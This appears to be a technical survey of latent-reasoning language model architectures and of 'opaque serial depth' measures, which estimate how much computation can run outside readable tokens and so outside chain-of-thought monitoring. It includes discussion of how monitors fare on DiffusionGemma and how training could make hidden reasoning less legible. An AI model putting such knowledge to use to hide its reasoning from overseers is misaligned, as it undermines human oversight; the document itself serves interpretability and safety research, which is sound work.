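To detect guessing, researchers can change one early step and leave the rest of the problem the same. A model that carries out the whole chain should change its answer to match. One that relies on the last few steps will often give the same answer as before, even if its overall accuracy is high. The test works better when no operation erases the effect of an earlier step, as in the new versions of LatentMathBench.

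Parallel shortcuts are harder to exclude. Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups without a mistake. If all the links are in the prompt, a model could follow them one at a time in ten rounds, but it could also look up where every link's target leads at the same time. After one round of this each link reaches two places ahead, after two rounds four, and after four rounds sixteen, so ten lookups need only four rounds. This requires the links to come in a suitable order, since attention can't look forward. *Testing for parallel reasoning in LLMs* points out that the number of layers sets a known limit on serial steps, but nobody knows in advance how much a model can do in parallel. It helps to compare problems whose operations depend on each other with problems that have the same number of independent operations. If a new model improves equally on both, it has probably become better at arithmetic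 in general. If it improves only on the dependent ones, greater depth or better use of the layers becomes a more likely explanation.

Better training alone can have a large effect, as Ashuach and colleagues found when they trained models on the intermediate results. Distinguishing that effect from the effect of added layers requires access to the model. With a tool like the logit lens, researchers could record the layer at which each intermediate value first appears. A model that uses its depth better would finish each step in fewer layers, while a deeper model could use as many layers per step as before but have more layers in total.

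Outsiders can't make this check for Astra, and OpenAI's statement about depth leaves open whether twice the depth accounts for a small part of Astra's improvement or most of it. If steps grew in proportion to layers, doubling the depth would explain a twofold increase over GPT-4, compared with the sevenfold increase on the original LatentMathBench. If steps grew as they did in the experiments of He and colleagues, it would explain nearly a fourfold increase, and by the *Think Fast* figure about a sixfold one. An open model that can repeat its layers a chosen number of times would allow a direct test of depth's effect, since the weights stay the same while the depth changes. Yudelson has started to run the *Think Fast* tests on one such model, Huginn.

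## What happens when deep states are fed back into early layers

Researchers can test how much the layer rule limits a model by comparing an ordinary model with one that lacks the rule. The second model uses *latent feedback*, which passes a deep hidden state from one position into lower layers at a later position. If the narrow token channel is a serious handicap, latent feedback should help a lot, especially on problems with many dependent steps. It does help a lot on small artificial tasks. On ordinary text the gains are smaller, and an ordinary model given the same amount of training computation can achieve much of the same improvement.

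### The Feedback Transformer

Fan and colleagues built an early model of this kind, the Feedback Transformer, in 2020. After each token, it combines the hidden states of all layers into one memory vector:

$$m_t = \sum_{l=0}^{L} a_l\, h_t^{l}$$

Training sets the weights $a_l$, which add up to 1. At later positions, every layer attends to these memory vectors instead of the states of the layer below it, so even the lowest layer can read a summary that includes the top layer's result.

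In one test, models were given computer programs of 100 statements, such as "set x to 5" or "if x is 4, add 1 to y", and had to report the values of the variables. To carry out a conditional statement, a model needs the current value of x, which may depend on an earlier conditional. With three variables, an ordinary four-layer transformer got 34% right, and doubling its layers raised this only to 47%. The Feedback Transformer got 99%. An LSTM, an older recurrent network, got 83% with three variables but only 32% with five, because it has to hold all the values in a single vector. The Feedback Transformer, which keeps a memory vector for every position, still got 93% with five.

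The gain on ordinary text was smaller. On a collection of Wikipedia articles, the Feedback Transformer reached a *perplexity* of 18.3, compared with 19.9 for an ordinary transformer of about the same size. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss per token, so a model with a perplexity of 18 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely tokens.

Training was slow, however, because the model had to finish every layer at one position before starting on the next position. On the Wikipedia text, training took 3.5 days instead of 1.2, even though all layers shared one set of keys and values to save time. A slowdown of that size would be very expensive for a large model, and the newer designs are meant to avoid it.

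### Hidden states in place of reasoning tokens

Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", uses feedback only while the model reasons. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a small model, to switch between writing text and a latent mode. In the latent mode, the model's next input is its top hidden state, called a continuous thought, instead of a sampled token.

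No text contains correct examples of such states, so Hao and colleagues first trained the model to write complete solutions, then replaced the written steps in stages. One or two continuous thoughts replaced the first step, then twice as many replaced the first two, and so on until no written steps were left. The loss covered only the remaining text, so a thought didn't have to resemble the step it replaced, as long as it helped the model predict what came next. Gradients can pass through the thoughts but not through sampled tokens. However, each thought depends on the one before, so training with $n$ thoughts takes $n+1$ forward passes in a row.

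One test task was school mathematics. Another, ProsQA, is a puzzle that gives the model statements about invented categories, such as "every yumpus is a rempus". The model has to decide which of two categories something belongs to by following a chain of up to six statements, while many other chains don't lead to the answer.

| How GPT-2 was trained | School mathematics | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
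| Written steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Same stages, filler tokens instead of thoughts | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Same stages, nothing instead of thoughts | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4% | 76.1% |

On ProsQA, Coconut did far better than the model with written steps while generating less than a third as many tokens. Hao and colleagues think it explores several paths at once, as in the theorem by Zhu and colleagues. To check, they made Coconut return to writing after one or two thoughts and recorded the probability of each category it might name next. In one puzzle, "lempus" had the highest probability after one thought, at 33%. After two thoughts, "rorpus", which lies on a different branch, had 87%, so Coconut apparently hadn't fixed on "lempus". But any language model spreads its probability over several words when the next word is uncertain, so these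 numbers don't show that Coconut followed each branch.

In the lower rows of the table, a model that went through the same stages of training, but with filler tokens in place of thoughts, did almost as well on ProsQA. This suggests that nearly all of the improvement there came from the staged training, and very little from the fed-back states.

The states mattered more in mathematics, where Coconut scored 10 points higher than the model with filler. Part of that lead may also come from training. Hao and colleagues cite an earlier method that removed the written solutions more gradually, one token at a time, and reached 30.0% without feedback.

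### Thoughts that a model doesn't need

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, tested whether such models use their thoughts at all. They studied Coconut and a related method, CODI, which trains a model's hidden states to match those of a second model that writes out its reasoning (*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, 2026). Both methods normally give the model six thoughts. They ended the latent mode early, after zero to five thoughts, and checked whether the answer changed.

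On ProsQA and a simpler logic test, the models usually reached their final answer without any thoughts. A model that wrote out its steps needed 92% of them to reach its final answer on ProsQA. Coconut may still use thoughts to search when they are available, but its high score doesn't depend on them. It may be searching within an ordinary forward pass, or have learned to answer without searching.

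On math problems the models did use their thoughts, though their answer was typically settled after the first half to two-thirds of them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied the logit lens to each thought and looked for the steps of a correct solution among the ten highest-scoring tokens. One problem asks how long someone spent on three crosswords of 10 minutes each and eight sudokus of 5 minutes each. Coconut's thoughts contained the subtotals, 30 and 40, and later the total, 70.

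For correctly answered problems, they found a complete solution this way in 93% of cases for Coconut and 71% for CODI, if numbers from the question also counted. Solutions taken from other problems turned up in at most 7% of cases, even with five tries. These thoughts look like compressed versions of ordinary written steps, each result leading to the next, rather than a search through alternatives.

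The method found longer solutions less often. For Coconut, the rate fell from 99% for two-step solutions to 38% for five-step ones, though only 13 correct answers had five steps. The models may represent longer solutions less reliably, or the method may miss them because it has trouble with decimals and multi-token numbers.

*Why Limit the Residual Stream to Layers and Not Tokens?* argues that Coconut loses facts because each new thought overwrites the previous one. On HotpotQA, where each question requires several facts, Coconut answered 10.4% of questions correctly, compared with 11.0% for a model with written steps. This gap is small, but Coconut's accuracy in school mathematics also fell as thoughts replaced more of the written steps. The paper adds a separate memory with learned controls for storing, retrieving and deleting facts, and finds improvements that grow with the number of replaced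 steps.

The keys and values of earlier thoughts stay in the KV cache, so "overwrites" is a little too strong. But the model still has to learn to retrieve the right ones, and a few stages of additional training may not be enough.

### A mixture of tokens that collapses into one

Soft Thinking feeds back a richer signal without any additional training. The program doesn't sample a token during the reasoning. It takes the probability $p_j$ of each likely token and feeds in the weighted average of their embeddings $e_j$:

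$$\text{input} = \sum_j p_j\, e_j$$

If a model assigns 60% probability to starting a proof with the even case and 40% to starting with the odd case, the next input is 0.6 times the embedding of "even" plus 0.4 times the embedding of "odd". In principle, the model could then work on both cases at once.

In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that it doesn't. They tested three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. The table gives the average scores.

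| Model | Sampled tokens | Soft Thinking | Soft Thinking with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.5% | 72.1% | 79.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.4% | 80.1% | 83.0% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 83.0% | 79.2% | 83.4% |

To see why Soft Thinking did worse, they examined nearly a million reasoning steps by QwQ-32B. At each step they ran the next forward pass separately on the mixture, the most probable token, and the second most probable token. The mixture gave nearly the same predictions as the most probable token, and usually very different ones from the second most probable token.

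The logit lens showed both options in the first two or three layers for mixtures of two tokens weighted 60% and 40%, but the weaker one faded in later layers, so the model drops the alternative within a single forward pass. Because the model always keeps the leading token, its reasoning ends up close to greedy decoding, which scored lower than sampling for two of the three models.

Adding random noise to the probabilities before mixing sometimes gives a different token the highest probability. The noise brought the scores back to slightly above those for sampled tokens. Wu and colleagues tried seven settings for the mixing before choosing one, so an advantage of one point or less is weak evidence that the mixture itself helps. Most of the recovery probably comes from restoring the randomness that sampling already provides.

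None of these models had seen mixtures during training, so the result doesn't rule out that a model could learn to use them. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found learned search only in models that had reasoned in vectors from the start. A fairer test would therefore include feedback in pretraining.

### The Full-bandwidth Transformer

The Full-bandwidth Transformer, which Wang and colleagues published in August 2026, does this while still writing ordinary text. At each position, it combines the embedding of the sampled token, $e_t$, with the top hidden state from the previous position, $h_{t-1}$:

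$$u_t = \left(W^H h_{t-1}\right) \odot \sigma\!\left(W^G e_t\right)$$

The result $u_t$ goes into the bottom layer. $W^H$ and $W^G$ are learned matrices, $\sigma$ maps each entry to a number between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The token thus controls how much of each part of the hidden state passes through. Wang and colleagues chose this form because a model that added the two could learn to ignore the hidden state, although a small experiment with a sum showed no sign of this. The extra computation is less than 1% of a forward pass.

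Training is the harder part, because each input now depends on the previous position's top layer. Wang and colleagues avoid going through the text one token at a time by running the whole text through the model several times:

$$h_t^{(1)} = f(e_t), \qquad h_t^{(k)} = f\!\left(e_t \otimes h_{t-1}^{(k-1)}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the pass number, $\otimes$ is the combination operation above, and $f$ is the full stack of layers, which also uses information from earlier positions through attention. The first pass is an ordinary forward pass. For the second, the program moves every top state one position to the right, combines it with the token there, and runs all positions again in parallel.

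In a text of four tokens, the second pass gives position 3 the state that position 2 had in the first pass. That state is slightly wrong because position 2 had not yet received anything from position 1. A third pass corrects this, and a fourth would make the states at all four positions identical to those the model would produce by processing the text one token at a time. A text of 8,192 tokens would need 8,192 passes to be exact, so the method relies on two or three passes giving a close enough approximation.

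To save computation, the first 75% of training uses only ordinary passes. In the remaining quarter, 22% of all training batches use two passes and 3% use three. The three-pass batches stabilized the model over long runs.

The structure of the passes suggests why so few batches were enough. With two passes, the model receives only states it computed without feedback. During generation, almost every state it receives was computed with feedback, and only the three-pass batches include that case. Besides the fixed token embedding, Wang and colleagues point to the separate prediction loss on each pass as a possible explanation, but they say the exact reason is still unclear. Some of their attempts to save even more computation did not stabilize.

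The models have 1 billion parameters and were trained on up to 400 billion tokens, then further trained to follow instructions. The table shows scores for the main version, trained on 400 billion tokens. MATH-500 contains competition math problems. HumanEval and MBPP are programming tests, scored on whether at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Benchmark | Ordinary, 400B tokens | Feedback model, switched off | Feedback on | Feedback on, prompt read twice | Ordinary, 1,000B tokens |
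|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 68.4% | 67.9% | 71.0% | 71.8% | 70.1% |
| MATH-500 | 46.4% | 46.0% | 45.4% | 48.4% | 47.4% |
| HumanEval | 44.9% | 46.5% | 47.2% | 47.6% | 50.0% |
| MBPP | 40.3% | 40.5% | 40.6% | 41.7% | 41.9% |

Feedback during generation clearly helped on the school mathematics test but made little difference on the other three. Processing the prompt a second time, with the states from the first pass, helped on all four. Overall, Wang and colleagues estimate that their models match or come close to ordinary models trained on about 1.5 times as many tokens.

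But with the extra passes, this version needed 1.28 times as much computation as ordinary training, and a version that used three passes throughout the last quarter of training needed 1.5 times as much. A developer with plenty of text might do about as well by training an ordinary model for longer. Feedback is more useful when good text is scarce, because the model learns more from each token.

The models also often wrote shorter solutions with feedback on, as expected if the hidden state carried results they would otherwise have to write down. This was clearest before instruction training and without worked examples in the prompt. Wang and colleagues suspect that the example solutions taught the model to write everything out again, because they came from ordinary written reasoning. They haven't tested this by training on solutions that the model wrote with feedback.

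### LIFT and its teacher

Repeated passes take a lot of compute and give only approximate results. The Latent Information Feedback Transformer (LIFT), published by Tirosh and colleagues in September 2026, avoids them for most of training by taking the states from another model, called the teacher.

A state in LIFT is a list of probabilities for the 1,024 most likely next tokens. The model receives the average of their embeddings, much as in Soft Thinking, but together with the sampled token. During training, an ordinary language model acts as a teacher, reading the text and producing these probabilities at every position. This supplies all of the model's inputs in advance, so it can train on the whole text in parallel. It learns to predict both the next token and the teacher's probabilities. When it generates text, it feeds back its own predictions. The last 10% of training removes the teacher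 to prepare the model for this.

Tirosh and colleagues used the S5 task to test whether feedback allows longer serial computation. The task is to track five objects through a sequence of rearrangements, and probably no model of fixed depth can solve it for long sequences. All their models had two layers and were trained on sequences of up to 16 rearrangements.

An ordinary transformer could handle 6 steps but was at chance from 12 steps on, even with eight times as much training. A recurrent feedback model, trained one position at a time, solved every length up to 16. With this model as its teacher, LIFT learned the task in parallel and worked well beyond the lengths it had seen, getting 96% correct at 32 steps and 65% at 64. Two layers can't do this without passing the running result back down, so these results are strong evidence that removing the bottleneck allows longer computation.

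The result was more limited with a weaker teacher, the ordinary transformer. LIFT got every 12-step list right, although the teacher got only 3% right. The teacher's states are correct early in a list, and the student may have learned from them how to apply one more rearrangement to a known result. But the student solved only half of the 16-step lists and failed on longer ones.

The teachers for LIFT's language models were also ordinary transformers, so we can't infer from success at 64 steps how long a computation these models can carry. The table shows results for models with 1 billion parameters. The arithmetic score is the surprisal of the correct answer in bits per byte. Lower is better for both arithmetic and perplexity.

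| Model | Perplexity | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIFT | 18.81 | 1.99 | 52.5% | 35.0% |
| LIFT with feedback switched off | 19.62 | 2.05 | 51.2% | 32.9% |
| Ordinary, same number of tokens | 19.79 | 2.03 | 50.5% | 32.9% |
| Ordinary, same computation | 19.17 | 2.07 | 51.6% | 34.8% |
| Ordinary, also trained to predict the teacher's probabilities | 19.40 | 1.95 | 52.0% | 34.8% |

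LIFT's perplexity is 5% lower than that of an ordinary model trained on the same tokens. The gap shrinks to 2% when the ordinary model gets the same amount of computation, enough to train on over 40% more text. The last row shows that learning from the teacher without feedback provides part of the improvement, and at this size that method did better than LIFT on arithmetic. Each model at this size was trained only once, so the smallest differences may be noise. The comparison also includes the computation used to run the teacher but apparently not the computation used to train it, and the teacher was trained on twice as many tokens as the student.

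Tirosh and colleagues also compared feedback methods in much smaller models, with 135 million parameters. With equal computation, the ordinary transformer reached a perplexity of 18.02, LIFT 18.04, and the Full-bandwidth Transformer 18.58. They had to write their own version of the Full-bandwidth Transformer because the original code wasn't available, and the method may work better in larger models. Although LIFT didn't improve perplexity, it did better than the ordinary transformer at arithmetic, where each result depends on the ones before.

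### Which layers are worth reading

The Full-bandwidth Transformer and LIFT both take their feedback from the top layer. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (December 3, 2026) questioned this choice because the top layer prepares the prediction of the next token, and the next position receives that token anyway. Results from slightly lower layers might add more information.

They tested this by feeding back the output of one layer at a time. The best source was layer 7 in a model with 8 layers and layer 8 in a model with 10. Using these layers instead of the top one lowered the loss by about 0.004 nats. (A *nat* is the unit of loss with natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits.) The difference is small and each layer had only one run, but it appeared in both models. Both of the best sources are close to the top, which is consistent with Fan and colleagues' earlier finding that higher layers make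 better memories.

Xiong and colleagues then built Attention Latent Feedback, which doesn't have to choose a single layer. Each layer of a transformer has two *sublayers*, one for attention and one for the feedforward network. Every sublayer $l$ reads the outputs of its own depth and all greater depths at the previous position. It combines them into a weighted average $g_l$, which it mixes into its usual input $x_l$:

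$$g_l = \sum_{i \ge l} w_{l,i}\, M_i\, v_i, \qquad \text{new input} = (1-r_l)\, x_l + r_l\, g_l$$

Here $v_i$ is the output of sublayer $i$ at the previous position, $M_i$ is a learned adjustment, and the weights $w_{l,i}$ sum to 1 for each $l$. The share of the mixture that comes from feedback is $r_l$. The formula omits a factor that brings both parts to the same scale. The model also adds a version of the top state from the previous position to each token's embedding. The last quarter of training uses two parallel passes.

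The models were mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. In models with 1.6 to 4.0 billion total parameters, the new design lowered the loss by 0.022 to 0.024 nats (a bit over 2% in perplexity), compared with 0.013 to 0.014 nats for the Full-bandwidth Transformer. In the largest model, the new design raised average accuracy on 17 tasks from 45.1% to 47.0%. Accuracy rose by about 3 points in mathematics and reading comprehension, but by less than 1 point on questions that mainly test knowledge.

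Most sublayers read only a short way up. Xiong and colleagues replaced the learned weights with a plain average over each sublayer's own depth and the next three, a span of two layers, and kept 89% to 94% of the improvement. That share fell as the models got deeper, so large models might benefit more from reading further up. In the models tested, early layers gained little from reading the top layers directly.

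Much of the benefit also comes from processing the prompt twice. On tasks that required a short written answer, feedback raised the share of exact matches from 37.5% to 39.7% when the model processed the prompt in two passes, but only to 38.0% with a single ordinary pass. Short answers give feedback few generated tokens to act on, so the effect could be larger with longer reasoning.

### Search, reuse or extra computation

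More training computation explains part of these gains. Xiong and colleagues estimate that an ordinary model would need 1.38 times as many tokens to match theirs, while their method takes 1.25 times the computation. That leaves an advantage of about 10% for a model of fixed size. If the model's size can change, they expect that using the extra computation to train a larger ordinary model would help about as much as their method.

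The models use the feedback. Switching it off removes most of LIFT's advantage and leaves Xiong and colleagues' model no better than an ordinary one. If the extra passes had helped only by training better weights, the improvement should have remained.

The evidence fits well with the explanation that feedback helps the model reuse earlier results. The sublayers mostly read results from just above their own depth, which they would otherwise have to compute again. Wang and colleagues also found that, in artificial sequences, the lower layers contained more information about the start of the sequence when feedback was on. Back-patching gave the same kind of benefit on questions with two lookups, but here the model has learned to produce it.

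There is much less evidence of search. Tracking permutations in S5 takes many serial steps, but each step only updates a known result, so the model never has to propose or compare options. In Coconut, the task that seemed to show search turned out not to need the continuous thoughts.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues also suggests that their language model doesn't run long unwritten computations. They rebuilt the KV cache for four finished solutions to competition problems, averaging 420 tokens, by processing all the tokens in parallel instead of one by one. After three passes, the rebuilt cache differed from the original by about 1.2%, and the most likely next token was the same at 99.9% of positions. Even with the original hidden states as input, rounding caused an error of about 1%.

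Their model has 24 layers, so three passes allow a chain of computation of at most 72 layers. During the original generation, feedback could have carried a chain through about 10,000. If the model had used it for a search over hundreds of tokens, three passes should have given clearly different states. The results that mattered over longer distances must have been in the written tokens, which the reconstruction had from the start, or have needed only a short computation. Four solutions are a small sample, and a small error could hide something important, but the result fits how the model was trained. In training with three passes, a state can affect the inputs at most two tokens later, so training didn't teach the model to use longer chains.

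Different training could change this. The recurrent teacher in the S5 test learned to carry a result through every step because it trained in sequence and the answer depended on it. Reinforcement learning already generates text in sequence, so it could also reward long hidden computations. Wang and colleagues describe how to calculate the gradients, including shortcuts that keep only the last few steps of feedback, but they haven't tried it.

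To test whether a model relies on a long computation that it hasn't written down, researchers could give it problems that need many rounds of search, such as the delivery routes, and rebuild its states with 3, 10 or 100 passes. If it could answer correctly only after many passes, even with all its written text available, it would be relying on such a computation. Researchers would still have to look inside the states to find out whether that computation was a search.

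## Hidden depth and the architectures that break the rule

With latent feedback, a chain of computation can continue from token to token without passing through the text. We can compare such a model with an ordinary one by its *opaque serial depth*, which is the length of the longest chain of computation a model can do between one interpretable step, such as a written token, and the next. This depth is low for an ordinary transformer and hardly changes with the length of the text, but it is thousands of times higher for some other designs.

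### Counting the steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the definition in March 2026. They use circuit depth rather than a count of layers, because people can disagree about what a layer is. Normalization, for instance, could be its own layer or part of another. The gates in their circuits handle numbers rather than single bits. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding them, or applies a function to one number.

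Adding $n$ numbers in pairs takes $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ rounds, so four numbers take two. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate the depth of a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. The first hidden layer multiplies and then applies a function, which takes 2 steps. The second multiplies, adds four numbers and applies a function, which takes 4. The output multiplies and adds four numbers, which takes 3, for a total depth of 9.

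A wasteful program can take more steps than a function needs, so they define a network's depth by the shallowest circuit $C$ that computes the same function $f$:

$$\mathrm{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{\text{paths } P \text{ in } C} \mathrm{Length}(P)$$

The circuit also has to be a reasonable size. Otherwise, an enormous lookup table covering every possible input would give any function a low depth.

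The *opaque* serial depth is the longest stretch of serial computation between points that someone has marked as interpretable. In an ordinary language model, those points are the tokens, so the longest stretch is a single forward pass at the end of the longest text.

Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is too hard, so the published figures are upper bounds on its depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds by hand for Google's open Gemma 3 models and got 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model. The bound for the smaller model is $4{,}370 + 8\log_2 T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens, so halving the text from its maximum of 32,768 tokens lowers the bound by only 8. They also wrote a program that does the calculation in seconds instead of hours, but its bounds are about 28% higher.

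### What counts as readable

The result depends heavily on which points count as interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest deciding this by testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from a point alone, or by looking at what training optimized that point for.

Sheffield and colleagues, at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, turned the training approach into a definite standard in a paper of November 2026. They call the resulting measure *NLS depth*. An output counts as interpretable if it meets these conditions:

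1. Pretraining taught the model to produce text there, or other material that people can understand, such as code or images.
2. The model can output only tokens that got their meaning from that pretraining.
3. Nobody has modified the model to treat the tokens as a different kind of data.

The last condition closes a loophole. If developers trained one network to turn a model's hidden states into paragraphs and another to turn the paragraphs back into hidden states, the model could pass its hidden states along as text. Every step would look like language, but the paragraphs would do little more than store those states.

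NLS depth doesn't depend on whether the text is readable, so it doesn't change if reinforcement learning makes a chain of thought garbled. Sheffield and colleagues chose this so that a company can calculate it before training a model. But a low NLS depth is therefore no evidence that anyone can follow the reasoning.

For a standard transformer, they give the approximation

$$\text{NLS depth} \approx L \cdot \left(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\right)$$

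where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ is the width (how many numbers each hidden state contains), $S$ is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. Take a model with 64 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens. The two logarithms are 13 and 17, so the depth is

$$64 \times (4 \times 13 + 17 + 17) = 64 \times 86 = 5{,}504$$

Most of the 86 steps in each layer go into adding up long lists of numbers:

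| Operation in one layer | Numbers to add | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Make queries, keys and values | 8,192 | 13 |
| Compare a query with a key | 128 | 7 |
| Average the values over the text | 131,072 | 17 |
| Combine the attention heads | 8,192 | 13 |
| Enter the feedforward network | 8,192 | 13 |
| Leave the feedforward network | 32,768 | 15 |
| Everything else | | 8 |

Doubling the length of the text adds one step per layer, or 64 in total. Doubling the width adds 256. Doubling the number of layers adds 5,504, so in practice the measure depends mostly on the layer count.

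The two groups' figures aren't comparable. A gate in Sheffield and colleagues' version can compute any function of two 32-bit values, so it often replaces several of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' gates. For Gemma 3 1B, Sheffield and colleagues get 1,954 and Brown-Cohen and colleagues get 4,490. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, almost as many as the example model, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues' figure for it, 11,662, is about twice the 5,504 that Sheffield and colleagues' method gives for the example model. Someone who mixed the two measures could mistake this gap for a real difference in depth. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that a company with a secret architecture report its depth as a multiple of a public model's, using the same method for both.

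Some of the depth that a single measure counts may be harmless. The model DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeatedly rescales tables of 16 numbers, which adds 12,200 steps over its 61 layers. These steps use no learned parameters and can't carry out any reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues consider the resulting high figure a flaw in their definition.

### Steps up, right and down

On the grid of positions and layers, every unwritten path in an ordinary transformer moves up through the layers, either staying at the same position or moving to later ones. Other designs add links that the layer rule excludes or make the grid taller. The table gives the longest unwritten chain, measured in layers or steps, for a model with $L$ layers that generates $T$ tokens.

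| Design | What it adds | Longest unwritten chain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | nothing | $L$ |
| Recurrent layers | steps to the right | up to $L + T$ |
| Continuous thoughts or latent feedback | steps down | about $L \times T$ |
| $k$ loops, separate caches | more steps up | $k \times L$ |
| $k$ loops, shared cache | steps up and down | grows with $T$ |
| Stored hidden memories | links between separate tasks | no limit from $L$ and $T$ |

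A *recurrent layer* passes a state from each position to the next within the same layer. On the small grid, the cell at position 2, layer 2 could influence layer 2 at positions 3 and 4. A path can take many steps to the right but can never go down a layer, so its maximum length is the number of layers plus the number of tokens. With 64 layers and 10,000 tokens, the limit is 10,064 steps. If paths could also go down, the limit would be the product, 640,000.

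Many current recurrent layers fall far below this limit because they have a parallel shortcut. In simplified form, the update in a Mamba layer multiplies the old state by one number and adds another:

$$s_t = a_t s_{t-1} + b_t$$

Both numbers come from the layer's current input, not from the old state. Two updates in a row therefore make a single update of the same form:

$$s_t = (a_t a_{t-1})\, s_{t-2} + (a_t b_{t-1} + b_t)$$

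A program can therefore merge neighboring updates in parallel, as with the permutations, so 10,000 updates take about 14 rounds. This is why Sheffield and colleagues count Mamba as only moderately deeper than a transformer, even when the program runs it one token at a time. They judge the DeltaNet layers in Kimi-K3 similarly, though they find the model's added depth somewhat concerning. An LSTM has no known shortcut like this, because its old state also helps decide how the next update works.

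Continuous thoughts add steps down, so 1,000 of them give Coconut 1,000 times the opaque depth of one forward pass.

### Why latent feedback changes only the hidden part

Latent feedback does the same while the model still writes ordinary text, but it doesn't lengthen the longest chain overall. If the 64-layer model writes 1,000 tokens, a chain that is allowed to pass through sampled tokens can run through 64,000 layers with or without feedback.

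Without feedback, information can return from the top layer to the bottom only through a token that people can read, so a hidden path is at most 64 layers long. Feedback adds a second route that bypasses the token. The model still produces tokens, but opaque depth is the length of the longest path that avoids them, and that path can now run through all 64,000 layers. By the approximation above, the NLS depth rises from 5,504 to about 5.5 million.

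Opaque depth is an upper limit set by the architecture. A trained model may use very little of it, as the Full-bandwidth Transformer apparently did, but a model trained differently could get closer to the limit.

Hidden memory can remove the ceiling. If a model saves vectors after one task, reads them in the next and saves the result again, the chain gets longer with every task. Notes in plain text don't have this effect. Sheffield and colleagues also count *test-time training*, in which a model updates its own weights while it works on an answer, because the weights can carry hidden results back to early layers, though they consider this classification debatable for the simplest versions.

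### A diffusion model with two very different scores

A *text diffusion model* starts with a block of random tokens, called a canvas, and repeatedly revises the whole block instead of writing from left to right. Google's DiffusionGemma uses canvases of 256 tokens and revises each one up to 48 times. Attention within the canvas runs in both directions, so later tokens can affect earlier ones.

Each revision passes the current text and a vector for every position to the next. Each vector mixes the embeddings of possible tokens, much as Soft Thinking does. People can read the text but cannot read the vectors directly.

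Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated the opaque serial depth under both assumptions about the vectors, using the DeepMind program and a text of 256,000 tokens:

| Model | Upper bound | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B, the comparable ordinary model | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the vectors are interpretable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
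| DiffusionGemma, if they aren't | 608,016 | 28.6 |

A hidden chain can run through all 48 revisions if the vectors aren't interpretable, but it ends after one if they are. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, though. The two DiffusionGemma figures imply about 12,400 steps per revision, so normal use would involve roughly 160,000 to 210,000 steps, or 8 to 10 times Gemma 4's figure.

To find out whether the vectors are interpretable, Engels and colleagues restricted them to the eight most probable tokens at each position, or to tokens with a probability above 3%. With either restriction, the model did as well as before on programming, mathematics and science tests. In 800 user conversations, the tokens above the 3% cutoff were mostly the token that ended up in that position, one from a nearby position, or a similar one. So the vectors seem to hold a short list of candidate words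 and little else that the model needs.

A list of candidates at each revision doesn't show how the model reached its answer, because any token can change at any time, and Engels and colleagues saw signs of reasoning out of order. Monitors nevertheless did about as well with DiffusionGemma as with Gemma 4. Engels and colleagues warn that this result depends on how Google trained the model, and that heavy reinforcement learning could make the vectors harder to read.

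Sheffield and colleagues still count DiffusionGemma as deep, because their rule treats a vector as hidden if pretraining never tied it to human-readable material, whatever researchers later decode from it. Companies can apply this rule before training, but the drawback is that it can't account for those later findings. For DiffusionGemma, the evidence so far favors the lower score.

Some diffusion models, such as LLaDA and Dream, pass only tokens from one revision to the next. They also have low depth under the Redwood standard, although Sheffield and colleagues suspect that the models' reasoning would be harder to follow than ordinary written reasoning.

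### Loops add layers without adding weights

A *looped transformer* runs the same block of layers several times at each position before it writes a token. Running a 60-layer block twice gives a chain of 120 layers with half the weights of 120 separate layers. On the grid, looping adds rows at the top.

If each loop keeps its own keys and values, the layer rule holds on the taller grid. Later positions can't read what loop 2 computed until their own loop 2. With $k$ loops, the hidden chain is $k$ times as long, but adding tokens doesn't lengthen it.

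Looping can support a very long computation at a single position. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (Liu, 2026) presents a looped model with only 7 million parameters that solved 97.9% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles and kept improving past 20,000 effective steps. People usually solve such puzzles by trial and error, so this result is closer to a long unwritten search than anything researchers have found in ordinary transformers, though a high score doesn't prove that the model searches.

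Liu also found that noisy updates in looped models tend to overwrite correct deductions and sometimes even finished solutions, and that later loops have trouble repairing the damage. Defenders of tokens warn about this buildup of errors. The new model reduces it by learning how much of each update to accept, so its results stay stable without being written out as tokens. But it is a tiny model for puzzles and similar reasoning tasks, and a large language model might benefit much less from extra loops.

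Language models have used fewer loops. Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter research model from 2025, ran with up to 64. According to the literature summary in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a forum post from September 2026, the later model Ouro used four loops, and Loopie, the largest at 20 billion parameters, used two.

### When loops share a cache

A separate cache for every loop takes a lot of memory. Huginn can optionally let several loops share one cache slot to save memory, and this sharing breaks the layer rule.

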